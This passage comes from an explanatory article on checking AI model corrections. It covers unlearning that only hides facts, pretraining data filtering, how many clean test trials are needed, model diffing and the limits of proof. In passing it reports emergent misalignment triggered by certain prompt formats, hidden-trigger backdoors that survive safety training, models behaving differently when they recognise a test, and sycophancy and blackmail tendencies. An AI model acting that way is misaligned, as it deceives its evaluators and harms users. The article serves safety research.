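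Direct edits can be just as shallow. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it no longer produced a secret it had memorised. Training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model. Fifty steps of training on related text that didn't contain the secret did not bring it back. An edit like this could last through ordinary use and still be undone by anyone who set out to reverse it.

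### Tests that disagree

Full retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers also use quicker tests of whether a fact has been removed. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked several of these tests on models whose contents were known in advance. Two small language models learned the birth cities of invented people. Kaleem then made copies that hid 48 of these facts by changing only the upper layers. The lower layers were unchanged, so the facts were certainly still there. For comparison, Kaleem also trained copies without those facts.

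The models' answers to the questions barely distinguished the copies. They scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means that a test can't tell two models apart and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read the city from the activations, scored between 0.81 and 0.91. Relearning speed scored between 0.65 and 0.80.

Both tests had worked on known cases, but they gave conflicting results on real methods for making a model forget. One method, RMU, scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted topic. After RMU, the probe found the right city no more often than in a model that had never learned it. But given the same extra training, the model relearned the facts faster than even the original model did. The probe detects only information in a simple form, so the model may have kept the facts in some other form.

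A third sign, present in every model that had been through forgetting, was an unusually low probability for the true birth city. A model that has never learned about a person should not assign that city an especially low probability. RMU made it about 3,000 times less probable than it was in the untaught model, and the other methods lowered it much more. Some of this drop was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people no model had learned about.

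The probability check needs no access to the weights, but it needs a matching model that never learned the facts. A developer who could afford to train one at full size could release it instead. *UNO* (2025) found that image models treated with the same forgetting methods relearned more slowly than a retrained model on one dataset and faster on another, so a method that removes some information may only hide other information.

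### Keeping an ability out from the start

If removal is hard to achieve and confirm, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology knowledge that could be misused. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on pretraining data filtered with a keyword list. In some versions, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. The strictest version removed about 8% of pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing time for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

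The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could. Some of those safeguards failed even after harmless training on encyclopedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

Even after filtering, the models could still use the missing information if somebody put it in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without such documents. Sycophancy and blackmail look more like tendencies, so a developer probably can't filter them out this way.

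Dropping whole documents also throws away useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. Token filtering made performance slightly worse in biology but had no visible effect on other subjects. The model could still learn to refuse medical questions, which the researchers tested because a model might have to understand a topic to refuse questions about it.

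Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's error on some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion weights. Biology error is the increase in error on biology test questions compared with the unfiltered model.

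| Method | Medical text needed (tokens) | Biology error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter documents | 0.10 million | +0.44 |
| Filter documents, then apply RMU | 0.15 million | +1.13 |
| Filter single tokens | 0.23 million | +1.01 |
| Filter documents and suppress during pretraining | 2.09 million | +0.59 |

Undoing the suppression applied during pretraining took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. The retraining still used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model had read in pretraining. That figure can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because one study measured the prediction of medical text and the other measured answers to specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they don't know whether the trend continues in larger models.

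All these methods require a developer to choose the unwanted subject before the most expensive stage of training. Discarding text may also hurt a model's performance more as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that, with enough computing power, using no quality filter worked best. The study concerned low-quality text, not dangerous text, but it suggests that large models can benefit from material that developers usually throw away.

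### How many clean answers are enough?

Most developers have to judge a correction by running the model and looking for the fault. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of showing the fault, the chance that *n* answers are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* clean answers, a developer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*.

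| Fault rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Faults at that rate in 1.2 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,200 |

Small tests can be very misleading. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 answers and a correction does nothing, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing the fault. A single failure also makes the conclusion much weaker. With one failure in 30,000 trials, the developer can rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,300.

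The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Asking 300 questions 100 times each gives 30,000 answers but provides little evidence about a fault that only a question outside that set would trigger. The formula also assumes that somebody recognises every failure. If an automatic grader misses half the failures, the developer needs twice as many clean trials. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, somebody has to read about 30 false alarms among the 30,000 answers.

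### Prompts that nobody tested

Even three million trials without a fault support a conclusion only about prompts like those tested. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code did well on normal prompts but gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of prompts that asked for a Python format. If one real prompt in 1,000 asked for such a format and no test prompt did, the model would give about 270,000 misaligned answers in 1.2 billion conversations that the tests would miss, however many trials were run.

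Developers can draw test prompts from past conversations, where privacy rules allow. But people find new uses for a model after its release, and a new version may attract different users. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In experiments, researchers have trained a model to show a behaviour only under a hidden condition, and the behaviour has survived safety training. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the resulting problem as a search for contexts that may be rare or unanticipated.

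Testers can speed up this search by writing prompts meant to provoke the fault. This works well for finding failures, but it doesn't show how often they occur in normal use. If the testers find no failures, the result is also hard to interpret, since they may not have thought of the right prompt.

### Comparing the network before and after

A developer who has corrected a model still has the old version. Comparing the internals of the two versions, known as model diffing, can reveal changes without anyone having to guess which prompt would expose them.

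The three features stored in two numbers show how this can work. Feature B has the direction (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose the same text, which has nothing to do with B, gives average activations of (0.3, 0.1) before fine-tuning and (0.2, 0.274) afterwards. The difference is (−0.1, 0.174). Reading it in the usual way gives −0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.1 for C, so the fine-tuning has pushed the network towards B even on unrelated text.

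*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this idea to real language models. It finds the tokens that the difference in activations makes more likely, and an AI model uses them to describe what the fine-tuning was for. *Diff Mining* uses the output probabilities instead, because a change can shift them slightly on unrelated text long before it alters the answer.

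*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) builds one dictionary of features for the original and altered versions of a model, and trains it to concentrate on the features that changed. The method was tested on ten models of 1 to 9 billion weights with known alterations, such as implanted false facts and emergent misalignment. It reliably found features that caused the new behaviour, and acting on them reduced that behaviour. This is much better than AI models have achieved by reading weights alone, but the task is easier because there is a clean copy to compare with.

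It can be hard to tell which differences come from the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes one remedy, in which researchers adapt a feature dictionary to the new model alone, to the new training data alone, and then to both together. Only features that appear solely in the combined case are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

It is also unclear which method works best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that one method was tested on catching individual prompts that trigger hidden behaviour and another on describing a whole model's fine-tuning, so their scores can't be compared. Most of the tests also used models with one narrow, deliberate change, whereas an ordinary update to a chatbot changes many things at once.

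A more basic limitation of model diffing is that it shows only what changed between two versions of a model, and a correction that suppresses a fault leaves its source unchanged. If fine-tuning adds a wrapper around an ability, the comparison will show the wrapper but not the ability, because both versions contain the ability. Model diffing is therefore better suited to finding a correction's side effects than to confirming that the fault has gone.

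### What a proof would need

Programmers can check ordinary software by proof, which is stronger than testing. For the averaging program, they can prove that, for any non-empty list of readings, the result multiplied by the number of readings equals their sum, assuming exact arithmetic. Writing such proofs by hand is laborious, but AI models can now do much of the work, and a proof checker can verify each step.

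People can also prove that a network behaves correctly if they can state exactly what it should do. The chime network has only four possible inputs, and checking all four proves that the weights 2 and 1 with a constant of −2 obey the rule. A language model has far too many inputs to check one by one. Even a faster method of proof would need a precise statement of the correct behavior, and nobody has one for "don't flatter the user" or "give good advice".

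A partial rule doesn't solve this. OpenAI could filter the word "goblin" out of Codex's output and prove that the filter never lets the word through. But the filter would also block it when a user was programming a game about goblins. OpenAI's actual instruction made an exception for relevant mentions, and no proof checker can apply that exception until somebody defines "relevant".
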